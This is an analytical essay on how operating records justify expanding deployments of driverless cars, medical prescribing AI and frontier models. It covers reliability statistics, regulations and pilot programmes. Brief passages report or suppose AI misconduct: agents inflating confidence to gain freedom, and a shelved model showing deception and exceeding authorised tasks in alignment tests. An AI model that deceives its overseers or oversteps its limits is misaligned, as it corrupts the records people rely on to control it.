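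The overconfidence of current agents is weak evidence that systems inflate their confidence to gain freedom, because it has a simpler explanation. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that rewarding right answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0 is not a proper scoring rule and should by itself make a model overconfident. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) adds that such rewards encourage guessing. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) found that models asked for help even when this was certain to lower their scores. One would not expect this from systems trained to avoid hand-overs, though answering questions is different from acting alone.

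If an agent is rewarded for getting approval, its confidence reports should cluster just above the approval threshold and leave a gap just below it. Ordinary overconfidence should not depend on the threshold. Developers could check for this by training two copies of an agent, one with a threshold of 70% and the other with a threshold of 90%. If the cluster moved with the threshold, the reward for approval would be the likely cause.

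## How much safe operation justifies a larger deployment?

Overstating its confidence doesn't make an agent succeed more often, so its operating record is harder to distort than its own estimate of its reliability. An operator can use the record to decide how many copies to run. But a good system rarely fails, and even a long run of successes is weak evidence that failures are extremely rare.

### The rule of three

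Suppose a delivery robot has the same chance, *p*, of hitting someone on every trip, whatever happened on earlier trips. Its chance of completing *n* trips without hitting anyone is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, since e^−3 is about 0.05. After *n* trips without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trips, the bound is about one failure in 333 trips. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trips.

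*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time if the true failure rate were above the bound. The probability that the robot is that safe isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible such safety was beforehand.

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, its developer would need, by the rule of three, 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles without a death, or about 275 million. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, gives this figure and concludes that existing fleets would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the distances required. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock said the most any developer had logged at the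 time was about 1.3 million miles. That many miles without a death would show, with the same confidence, only that the car was no more than about 210 times as deadly as a human driver.

The test is also hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver has only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times safer has a 74% chance. If deaths do occur, the developer needs many more miles to tell a safe car from an unsafe one. Showing that cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles with the ordinary statistical method, and a fleet exactly 20% safer would cause about 43 deaths over that distance.

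Claims about more common failures take fewer miles to test. Fortune's figures of 2.29 million injuries in 3 trillion miles imply one injury per 1.3 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would support a claim to match that rate. A low injury rate would not by itself show that the death rate is also low.

### Counting what engineers already believe

The rule of three does not use anything the developer knew before the first trip. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge by starting from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updating it with the record. But few engineers could justify a complete prior for a new kind of car, and when the record contains no failures, the answer depends heavily on the details of the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs that engineers can defend. It then uses whichever prior consistent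 with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

In one example from Zhao and colleagues, engineers are 90% sure before any road testing that their car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. They want to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as human drivers. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the car is only slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because a much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone during the test.

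The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Over 69 million miles, a safe car has a 99% chance of causing no deaths and a dangerous one has a 47% chance. A clean record is therefore about 2.1 times as likely from a safe car, which is just enough to raise the odds to 19 to 1, so the engineers need only a quarter of the 275 million miles.

If they were only 10% sure at the start, they would need 476 million miles, more than the rule of three requires. The saving in miles comes entirely from the earlier evidence, such as tests of a simple emergency-braking system, so it is only as trustworthy as that evidence. Once people have died, engineers can instead need more miles than with the ordinary method. With 43 deaths, engineers who began 90% sure would need 79 billion miles to support a claim of 20% greater safety, about 16 times as many. The ordinary method does not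 allow for the worst prior that fits their beliefs.

### A claim about the next period only

An operator who wants to run a fleet for another year may only need to know that it will probably get through the year without a mishap, and doesn't need to know its lifetime failure rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how far ahead a record without mishaps can support such a prediction. They call that period the confidence horizon.

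Their calculation starts with *P*, the probability that the system's failure rate is exactly zero. With probability 1 − *P*, the system has a flaw that makes it fail at some unknown rate *q*. After *n* clean trials, the chance that the next *m* will also be clean is

*R* = [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*n* + *m*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*n*]

The denominator is the chance of the clean record so far, and the numerator is the chance of that record plus *m* more trials without failure. Nobody knows *q*, so the method uses the value that makes *R* smallest. The formula comes from *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013), which also proves that spreading the flawed system's probability over many failure rates can't produce a lower *R* than the worst single rate.

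Take a system with a 90% chance of never failing and a record of 1,000 clean trips.

| Failure rate if the system is flawed | Chance that a flawed system would have a clean record | Chance that the system is flawed, given its record | Chance of 1,000 more clean trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.0005% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,400 | 49% | 5.2% | 97.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 9.1% | 99.1% |
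| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 9.9% | 99.9% |

A flaw that causes frequent failures would almost certainly have shown up already, and one that causes very rare failures will probably stay hidden for another 1,000 trips. The dangerous flaws are those in between, which are rare enough to have gone unnoticed so far but common enough to cause failures soon.

To find the minimum of *R*, let *x* stand for (1 − *q*)^*n*, the chance that a flawed system gets through the first *n* trials. If *m* equals *n*, then *R* is (0.9 + 0.1*x*²)/(0.9 + 0.1*x*). Setting its derivative to zero gives *x*² + 18*x* − 9 = 0, so *x* is about 0.487 and *R* is about 97%. If *m* is 10*n*, the *x*² becomes *x*¹¹, and the minimum is about 93%, where *x* is about 0.78. Only the ratio of future to past trials matters, so the same figures apply after a thousand trips or a million.

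The chance of no failure never falls below 90%, however many future trials there are, because a flawless system would never fail. But for 100 times as many future trials as past ones it is only 90.5%, so almost all the confidence comes from the original belief rather than the record.

Searching for the worst *q* matters because an assumption that sounds pessimistic can understate the risk. Suppose an engineer assumes that a flawed system is equally likely to have any failure rate from 0 to 100%. The average rate is then 50%, but most of the possible rates are so high that a few clean trips rule them out. Under that assumption, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 trips is about 0.006%, compared with 2.6% in the worst case.

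### What a zero failure rate means

Bishop and colleagues count only mishaps caused by the design of the self-driving function, not those caused by a burst tyre or a reckless driver in another car. They think a system could plausibly be free of such design faults, and so have a failure rate of exactly zero, if it has a simple job in a controlled place. An example is a truck in an open-pit mine with a well-checked monitor that brakes for obstacles. They don't claim this for a car that relies on machine learning in city traffic.

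For such a car, they use a very low failure rate in place of zero, which works as long as that rate adds little risk over the period. In their example, the developer is 80% sure that a car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accident during testing. With these figures, the developer can plan further driving of up to three times the distance already covered. After one month without an accident with one car, the developer can run three cars for a month, and then nine. After a month with nine cars, the total is 13 car-months, which supports another 39, or a little over four months if the fleet stays at nine.

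If each car drives 10,000 km a month, the approximation is accurate for up to about 100 car-months. By then, the cars would have had a 1% chance of an accident even at the assumed low rate, and the approximation gets steadily worse with more driving. To go beyond 100 car-months, the developer can use an exact version of the formula and collect other evidence, such as more simulated driving, to support a lower rate.

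A single mishap ends the calculation, because a system that has failed can't have a failure rate of zero. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this as realistic. When engineers believe a product is practically free of design faults and one makes it fail, they normally take it out of service and look for the cause. But the method can't cover the whole life of a large fleet, because even a fleet that meets a standard of one accident per 100 million kilometres has a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million and a 50% chance in its first 70 million. Ordinary statistics can estimate the rate after many accidents, but Bishop and colleagues did not yet have a method for estimating it after only one or two.

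### The horizon shrinks when the fleet grows

The confidence horizon is measured in units of operation, such as vehicle-months, so a larger fleet uses it up faster. In the example Bishop and colleagues use most, *P* is 92% and the operator wants a 95% chance of no mishaps. The horizon is then five times the operation so far. If the fleet stays the same size, two months without a mishap justify operating for another ten.

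If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the fleet's total operation grows with the square of the time since production began. Reaching *k* + 1 times the current total therefore takes √(*k* + 1) times as long, so the horizon in calendar time is √(*k* + 1) − 1 times the time already passed. When *k* is 5, this is about 1.45, so a year of safe operation justifies about 17 more months. The production rate cancels out because a factory that makes ten times as many vehicles uses up the horizon ten times as fast but also collects evidence ten times as fast.

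A sudden increase, however, shortens the horizon because the new vehicles start using it up before they have added to the record. After five years of steady production, the horizon is 7.2 years. Opening a second identical factory cuts it to 5.8 years, and quadrupling production instead cuts it to 4.5. After quadrupling, the horizon takes three years to return to 7.2 if there are no mishaps.

The same effect is larger at the end of a small pilot. Suppose five vehicles operate for two years without a mishap. Those 120 vehicle-months support 600 more, enough to run the same five vehicles for another ten years. If the operator starts adding ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months last only about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and then ten, they last more than 15 months. An operator can therefore choose how fast to expand by deciding how much time it wants between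 a warning sign and the end of the period its evidence covers.

### New software, new cities and new seasons

These calculations assume that the chance of failure stays the same. Updating the software or moving the cars to another city may change it, and a test in summer provides little evidence about driving on ice. A small fleet may also miss conditions that a large one will meet, since one test car can't sample every region where a thousand will drive.

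If engineers were certain that a new version, B, was no worse than the old version, A, they could add the two driving records. Zhao and colleagues calculated what happens when they are less certain. A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and its engineers started out 90% sure that it was 100 times safer than human drivers. Together, the record and that initial belief are enough for 95% confidence that A is at least as safe as human drivers. The engineers want the same confidence about B.

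If they are 99% sure that B is no worse than A, B needs another 19 million miles without a death. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. The second figure looks paradoxical because B needs more than twice the testing that A needed, even though B is probably at least as safe and A's record counts in B's favour.

This is because the engineers have stated different beliefs about the two versions. They had direct reasons to think that A was extremely safe, but they have said only how B compares with A. In the worst case that fits their beliefs, there is a 20% chance that A is nearly perfect and B is slightly more dangerous than a human driver. A's clean miles are no evidence against this possibility, because a nearly perfect A would also produce them. Only miles driven by B can rule it out. Past a certain point, more clean miles from A even increase the number B needs, because they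 suggest that A is so safe that B may well be worse. If the engineers could justify being 90% sure of B directly, they could assess it from scratch and would need only 69 million miles.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) includes a direct belief of this kind. In its example, a car has driven in a city through autumn and winter, and an assessor wants to know how much evidence that record provides about spring and summer. Difficult situations, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of situations in winter and 9% in summer. The assessor is 90% sure that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, and 80% sure in advance that the car fails in at most one situation in 10,000 in each season.

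The assessor has to support a less strict claim, that failures occur in at most one in 1,000 summer situations. With 200 failure-free summer situations and no winter record, the assessor can be 84.4% confident of it. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer situations would. Further winter driving adds little, because it can't remove the assessor's doubt about whether summer is no more dangerous than winter.

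In this case, old evidence therefore keeps about an eighth of its value, whereas assessors often count all of it or none of it. The discount depends on how the new conditions compare with the old. If the car went from summer to winter instead, an assessor would have little reason to be 90% sure that the new season was no more dangerous. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also assume that the car itself stays the same and leave software updates to future work, although a developer may update the software more than once a season.

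### What the log leaves out

A record can also mislead because it is too coarse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a car's driving software. The monitor can fail by intervening when it should not or by not intervening when it should. Some logs record which of these failures happened, while others record only that the monitor failed.

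The two logs support the same conclusions until a failure occurs, after which the conclusions can differ greatly. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then an error. With the coarse log, the assessor seems to need roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain the earlier confidence. With the detailed log, the assessor needs about 10 trillion.

The type of error matters because a good monitor might almost never make one type. Suppose an assessor thinks that a good monitor could miss a hazard about once in a quadrillion decisions. If the log shows a missed hazard, this monitor is very unlikely to be a good one. If the log shows only "one failure", the assessor can't tell whether it was a missed hazard or a false alarm, which a good monitor could easily have raised. If the assessor thinks a good monitor might never miss a hazard, then in the worst case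 no number of correct decisions can restore confidence after one miss.

The coarse log leads to overconfidence even with a conservative method, because the method is conservative only about the information it is given. Salako and Muhammad suggest that an assessor with a coarse log should calculate the result for every combination of failure types that fits the total and use the lowest. This removes the false confidence but may leave almost no confidence at all, so recording the type of each failure from the start is better.

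They also examined the assumption that each trial is independent. If a car spends long periods in easy conditions, it can build up a long run without failures even though it fails often elsewhere. When the assessor has some doubt about independence, worst-case confidence at first rises with the number of failure-free trials and then starts to fall, because a very long run without failures begins to suggest that the car has met only easy conditions.

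### Release early or wait?

The evidence needed to justify a mass release is easiest to collect after the release. Showing that self-driving cars are 10% safer than human drivers would take about 22 billion miles by the ordinary method behind the 5-billion-mile figure. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need more than 4,000 years to cover that distance, while American drivers together cover it in under three days.

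Some researchers conclude that waiting for strong proof is itself dangerous. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) uses a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves to compare early and late releases of self-driving cars. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators require cars to be nearly perfect, so sales start only in 2040 and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Across 500 scenarios with different rates of adoption and improvement, early release always saved more lives in the long run, and in most scenarios it also did so in the near term.

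Early release wins in the model for two reasons. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the meantime, and cars that drive more miles improve sooner. Kalra herself thought the right moment was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", because public anger over one crash could halt the whole industry. (RAND discloses that her husband co-founded a self-driving company and says that this had no influence on the research.)

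The model's weak point is its assumption that cars released in 2020 are 10% safer than human drivers, which a regulator could not have known when making the decision. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. If a car that seems 10% safer is in fact 50% more dangerous, an early mass release causes extra deaths from the first day, and the model's comparison doesn't apply until someone discovers the problem and the developer fixes the car.

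Koopman and Wagner (2020) make this objection in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, but they don't ask for proof in advance either. They would allow a release if the best estimate is that the car is safe enough, even if that estimate is very uncertain. The developer must also test as much as is practicable, follow established engineering standards, monitor the cars in use and fix problems quickly, and have a strong safety culture. They warn against setting a low standard for release on the grounds that updates will fix the car later.

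They doubt that testing alone could be enough, because there are so many different rare events. In their example, a developer collects 100 million miles of road data, uses it to build 10 billion miles of simulation, and checks the results with 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens once every 100 million miles on average has a 37% chance of being absent from the road data. If there are 100 such events, about 37 will be missing from the data, and a car will meet one of them every 2.7 million miles on average.

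Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give another reason for caution early on. Suppose experts are 99% sure that the chance of a disaster on each use of a system is at most one in a billion, but if they are wrong it could be as high as one in a thousand. The overall chance could then be about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Lowering the experts' figure to one in a trillion would make almost no difference unless they also became surer of it.

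Safe operation reduces this doubt only slowly, so in the meantime the operator's best protection is to limit how much the cars drive. If the cars were twice as deadly as human drivers, a fleet that drove 10 million miles in its first year would cause about 0.2 deaths on average, while a fleet covering 1% of American driving would cause more than 600. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears. Kalra and Groves give a good reason not to wait for near-perfection, but that reason doesn't justify a large first release. Starting small does delay the benefits if the cars turn out to be as good as hoped.

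Koopman and Wagner want developers to investigate near misses as well as accidents, since near misses are more common and can reveal a problem before anyone dies. But each fix changes the software, so part of the old record no longer counts as evidence that the software is safe. They note that nobody could afford to repeat a full road-testing campaign before every update. Zhao and colleagues suggest a partial solution for cars with a simple safety monitor that can stop the car when the driving software makes a mistake. If the monitor stays the same and prevents most of the accidents, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the driving software changes. This is only an approximation, because new driving software can make new kinds of mistakes that the monitor may not catch.

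## How are driverless cars, medical AI and frontier models released in stages?

Regulators and companies that release a risky system in stages rarely calculate how likely it is to fail. They usually expand the release after a fixed number of cases, an audit or a decision by officials or executives. They also tend to plan how to loosen a limit in more detail than when to tighten it again.

### A speed limit in international law

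UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself within its lane while the driver stays ready to take over. The first version came into force on 22 January 2021 and allowed the system on motorways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant in traffic jams, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a record of the rule's history. The roads had to exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. In June 2022 the member countries raised the limit to 130 km/h.

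A car at 130 km/h has 4.7 times the kinetic energy it has at 60 km/h. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it needs about 130 metres to stop instead of 28. It therefore has to notice a stationary lorry from at least 100 metres further away, and success in traffic jams is little evidence that it can do so.

The countries acted before they had a long operating record. Germany proposed the higher limit in September 2020, four months before the 60 km/h rule came into force. Minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs describe experts from ten other countries and the European Commission as "rather supportive", while Switzerland's expert opposed the new speed. According to Driving Vision News, the amendment built on experience in various countries. There can't have been much of it, because by June 2022 Honda had leased out about 100 cars with a comparable system in Japan, and Mercedes had been selling its version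 in Germany for only a month.

The higher limit came with stricter technical requirements. GlobalAutoRegs lists new provisions on lane changes, emergency vehicles, data collection and the "minimal risk manoeuvre", a fallback that brings the car to a stop if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. Future Transport-News reported that the car must also record when the system is active and when it starts a lane change. These data help build the operating record that was missing in 2022.

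The 130 km/h limit is a maximum, and a manufacturer can choose a lower speed. Mercedes got German approval for 95 km/h in December 2024. A national authority approves each type of car and can withdraw its approval if the cars don't conform. Approval in one country is little evidence that a car can follow the traffic rules in another. In May 2026 the UN's working group was reviewing proposals, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that would make manufacturers summarise their safety evidence for each territory where the system can operate. Authorities in the other territories would also get at least 30 days' notice before an approval. Industry associations opposed compulsory notice but were willing to share the documents.

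### Robotaxis

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, did the opposite, starting on ordinary streets and leaving motorways until last. For years a safety driver sat in each car, ready to take over. In October 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, and in August 2023 it gained permission to charge for them throughout San Francisco. It opened motorway rides to the public in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Motorways have no pedestrians or junctions, but crashes there happen at higher speeds, and a car that stops in a fast lane because it is unsure creates a new danger.

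By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five US cities, according to DoNews' *Waymo自动驾驶出租车事故率较人类司机低95%* (2026). Waymo estimates that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). This implies about 1,025 such crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo. Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

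The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles. It found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, at 1.28 per million miles against 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo had roughly 64 crashes over that distance and human drivers would have had about 200, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

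Such comparisons are still difficult. Hughes (2026) complains in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Waymo has to report even minor collisions, while DoNews notes that the police never record about 60% of the crashes in which human drivers cause damage, so Waymo could look worse than it is. An average can also hide worse results in one city, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception.

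The record is weaker evidence about deaths. Without any deaths, 271 million miles would be almost exactly enough to show, by the rule of three, that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, but Waymo's record isn't free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but the crash still counts in the comparison because the human death rate also includes crashes involving drivers who did nothing wrong. Human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so a difference of one or two would prove little.

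Driverless cars can also have faults that don't show up in their crash rate. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Cars can make this kind of error many times before anyone gets hurt. A software recall can mean updating the cars while they stay in service, so it is a mild way to tighten a limit.

In 2023, a robotaxi company in California needed permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and to serve the public. It also needed approval from the state's utilities commission to charge fares. That August, the commission let Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. At the DMV's request, Cruise halved its fleet, to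 at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, which was its fallback after a collision. This dragged her about 6 metres and made her injuries worse. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information about them. Cruise soon stopped running driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis a year later.

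The crash revealed a specific fault that every car in Cruise's fleet shared. The DMV hadn't calculated a new crash rate for the company, and one crash would hardly have changed it. The second reason matters even more for staged release, because a regulator can rely on an operating record only if the company reports it honestly.

### Prescriptions in Utah

In Utah, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive certain rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. It used this power for Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments through an app. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how oversight loosens:

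1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it reaches the patient.
2. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions alone, and a physician reviews them each day.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week until the pilot ends in October 2027.

The pilot also has a severity cap that doesn't loosen. The AI treats only adults whose acne isn't severe, and it can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, not tablets. A typical mistake might irritate the skin or waste a few weeks on a useless cream. However, the cap doesn't limit the harm if the AI misses another illness that is causing the spots, because even a harmless cream could delay the right treatment.

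Physician approval also limits how much harm an error can do, since the physician can stop a bad prescription. A review the next day can only shorten the harm, and a weekly sample may miss it. The important change is therefore the end of physician approval after the 100th patient, when there is the least evidence. By the rule of three, an error rate of up to 3% is still plausible after 100 patients without an error, and up to 0.5% after 600.

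These figures hold only if the reviewers notice every error, and a reviewer who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may check the next one less carefully. If the reviewers notice only half of the errors, the limits double to 6% and 1%.

An AI is also unlikely to get through 100 cases without a disagreement. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is under 2%. If reviewers disagreed with 4 recommendations in 100, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as about 9%. If they disagreed with 24 in 600, it could be as high as about 6%. But a disagreement isn't always an error, because two dermatologists may prefer different creams for the same face. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, which describes how such pilots normally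 run, therefore calls for companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI, compared with how often human clinicians disagree with one another. They should also publish the date of each change of phase and the results that justified it.

Utah's agreement with Nolla (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) adds some outside control. Nolla can't change its plan unless the state agrees in writing, its terms of service can't exclude liability for harm, and auditors vetted by the state can examine its data. The waiver covers only state rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor who spoke to ASCO AI in Oncology, questioned whether the system also needed approval as a medical device under federal law.

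### Renewing blood thinners

An earlier pilot in Utah requires more reviews but covers riskier drugs. An AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a physician to review every renewal before it is issued for the first 250 patients, and after it is issued for the next 1,000. Physicians then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. If the reviews found no errors, the plausible error rate would be at most 1.2% after the first 250 patients and 0.24% after all 1,250.

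The list of permitted drugs leaves out controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers, but includes apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. Errors should be rarer than with new prescriptions because a clinician has already chosen the drug and dose, but they can do far more harm. For example, the AI might renew apixaban for someone who has started to bleed internally. Refusing a renewal can also be dangerous, since a patient who runs out of apixaban may have a stroke.

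It is unclear how much evidence each class of drug needs. The agreement counts 250 patients in total, but Medical Economics (2026) reported 250 reviews for each class. If 250 patients were spread evenly over nine classes, each class would have about 28. Even if reviewers found no errors among 28 patients on blood thinners, the true error rate for that class could plausibly be about 10%.

After the first 1,250 patients, the sampling would find rare errors slowly. If the AI made a mistake in one out of every 200 renewals and physicians reviewed 5% of all renewals, they would see an average of one mistake for every 4,000 renewals, in which the AI would have made about 20.

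The agreement requires Doctronic to measure several things, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a human review. It sets the number of patients required before each change of phase, but no minimum result on these measures and no error rate that would send the pilot back a phase. If Doctronic breaks its obligations and can't produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement lapses. Either side can also end it at any time for any reason.

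The first serious demand to tighten the limits came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which was not part of the agreement and learned of the pilot only after the deal was made. In April 2026 it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This is a good answer about current patients, but it doesn't settle whether the reviews should stop after 250. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the incidents reported so far posed no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered a further condition, access to each patient's health records, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

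Utah may turn these stages into legal categories. A draft law from November 2026 distinguishes AI that only assists, AI that acts before a clinician reviews the result, and AI that treats patients "without meaningful review". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a review is meaningful only if a clinician evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient. The daily reviews in Nolla's pilot would not meet this definition.

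### Frontier models: misuse and error

Growing confidence in a robot or an acne app is a reason to give it more freedom, but when the risk is misuse, growing confidence in a system can be a reason to give it less. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believed that Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and the better it was at this, the more useful it would be to a criminal.

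In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the aim was to give the software industry time to prepare. He reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The partners included Microsoft, Google, Cisco and JPMorganChase, according to WaveSpeed. The summary *Project Glasswing* notes that Anthropic monitored the partners' use for signs of misuse but didn't block it, because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers.

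Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. By September, one model was available in two versions, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Fable 5.1 refuses high-risk cybersecurity and life-science requests or passes them to a weaker Claude model, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes these safeguards for vetted users.

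Unlike most hand-overs, which pass difficult cases to someone more capable, this one passes dangerous requests to a less capable model, because its answers could do less harm. It also makes false alarms less disruptive for users. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of malicious requests but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 100 harmless requests for each malicious one. Refusing them all would annoy many honest users, who might prefer a weaker answer to none.

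A small release to trusted partners can show where a model makes mistakes. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to use what it learned from Mythos Preview in later Claude models. But even a perfect record among these partners would give little evidence about how criminals would use the model, because the partners were chosen as people unlikely to attack anyone. The rule of three doesn't help either, since it assumes a constant chance of failure, while attackers look for weaknesses and share them. A decision to release the model more widely therefore has to be based on tests in which people try to break the safeguards, and on how many flaws the defenders have already fixed. Anthropic can withdraw access later, but attackers could still use the flaws they had already found with the model.

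OpenAI faced a different problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Vetting users would not have solved this. An agent that exceeds its instructions can harm even a well-intentioned bank, which may have more to lose than most users. A deceptive model could also make its operating record look better than it is, which weakens the argument for starting with a small release and monitoring the results. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

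One model can raise both concerns, and a safeguard against one may not help with the other. For example, a filter that blocks questions about hacking doesn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong files during ordinary work.

### What moves the limits

| Case | What the limit covers | What loosens it | Who decides | What tightens it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation 157 | Speed and type of road | New technical requirements and approval of each type of car | Member countries and national authorities | Withdrawal of approval |
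| Robotaxis in California | Safety driver, fleet size, territory | Testing, crash records and permits | The company and two state agencies | Recall, smaller fleet or suspension |
| Utah pilots | List of treatments, physician review | A set number of patients | The state and the company | New conditions or an end to the agreement |
| Mythos-class models | Who can use the model, and for what | Safeguards against misuse | Anthropic | Stricter safeguards or loss of access |
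| GPT-6.1 Astra | Any release | Better results in alignment tests | OpenAI | Poor results in those tests |

The system's own uncertainty matters only for single cases within a stage, and none of these limits loosens because the system reports higher confidence. Nolla's AI must pass a patient to a doctor if it can't "confidently select a treatment", according to the news summary *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors* (2026). Medical Economics reports that Doctronic's AI also defers to a clinician when it is uncertain. A car under Regulation 157 prompts its driver to take over when it reaches a situation it can't handle.

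This division of labour makes sense because uncertainty estimates suit decisions about one patient or one stretch of road, but a single flaw can make them all wrong, so deciding how many patients the system should treat requires outside evidence.

A count of cases is weak outside evidence by itself. It shows how much the state could have learned but not what it learned, and an AI that makes ten serious errors reaches its 250th patient as quickly as one that makes none. Someone has to judge whether the results are good enough, and that person may have an interest in the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI each decide whether to release models they would profit from. OpenAI has shelved a model, so such a company can hold back, but outsiders have little way of knowing how often it should have held back and didn't.

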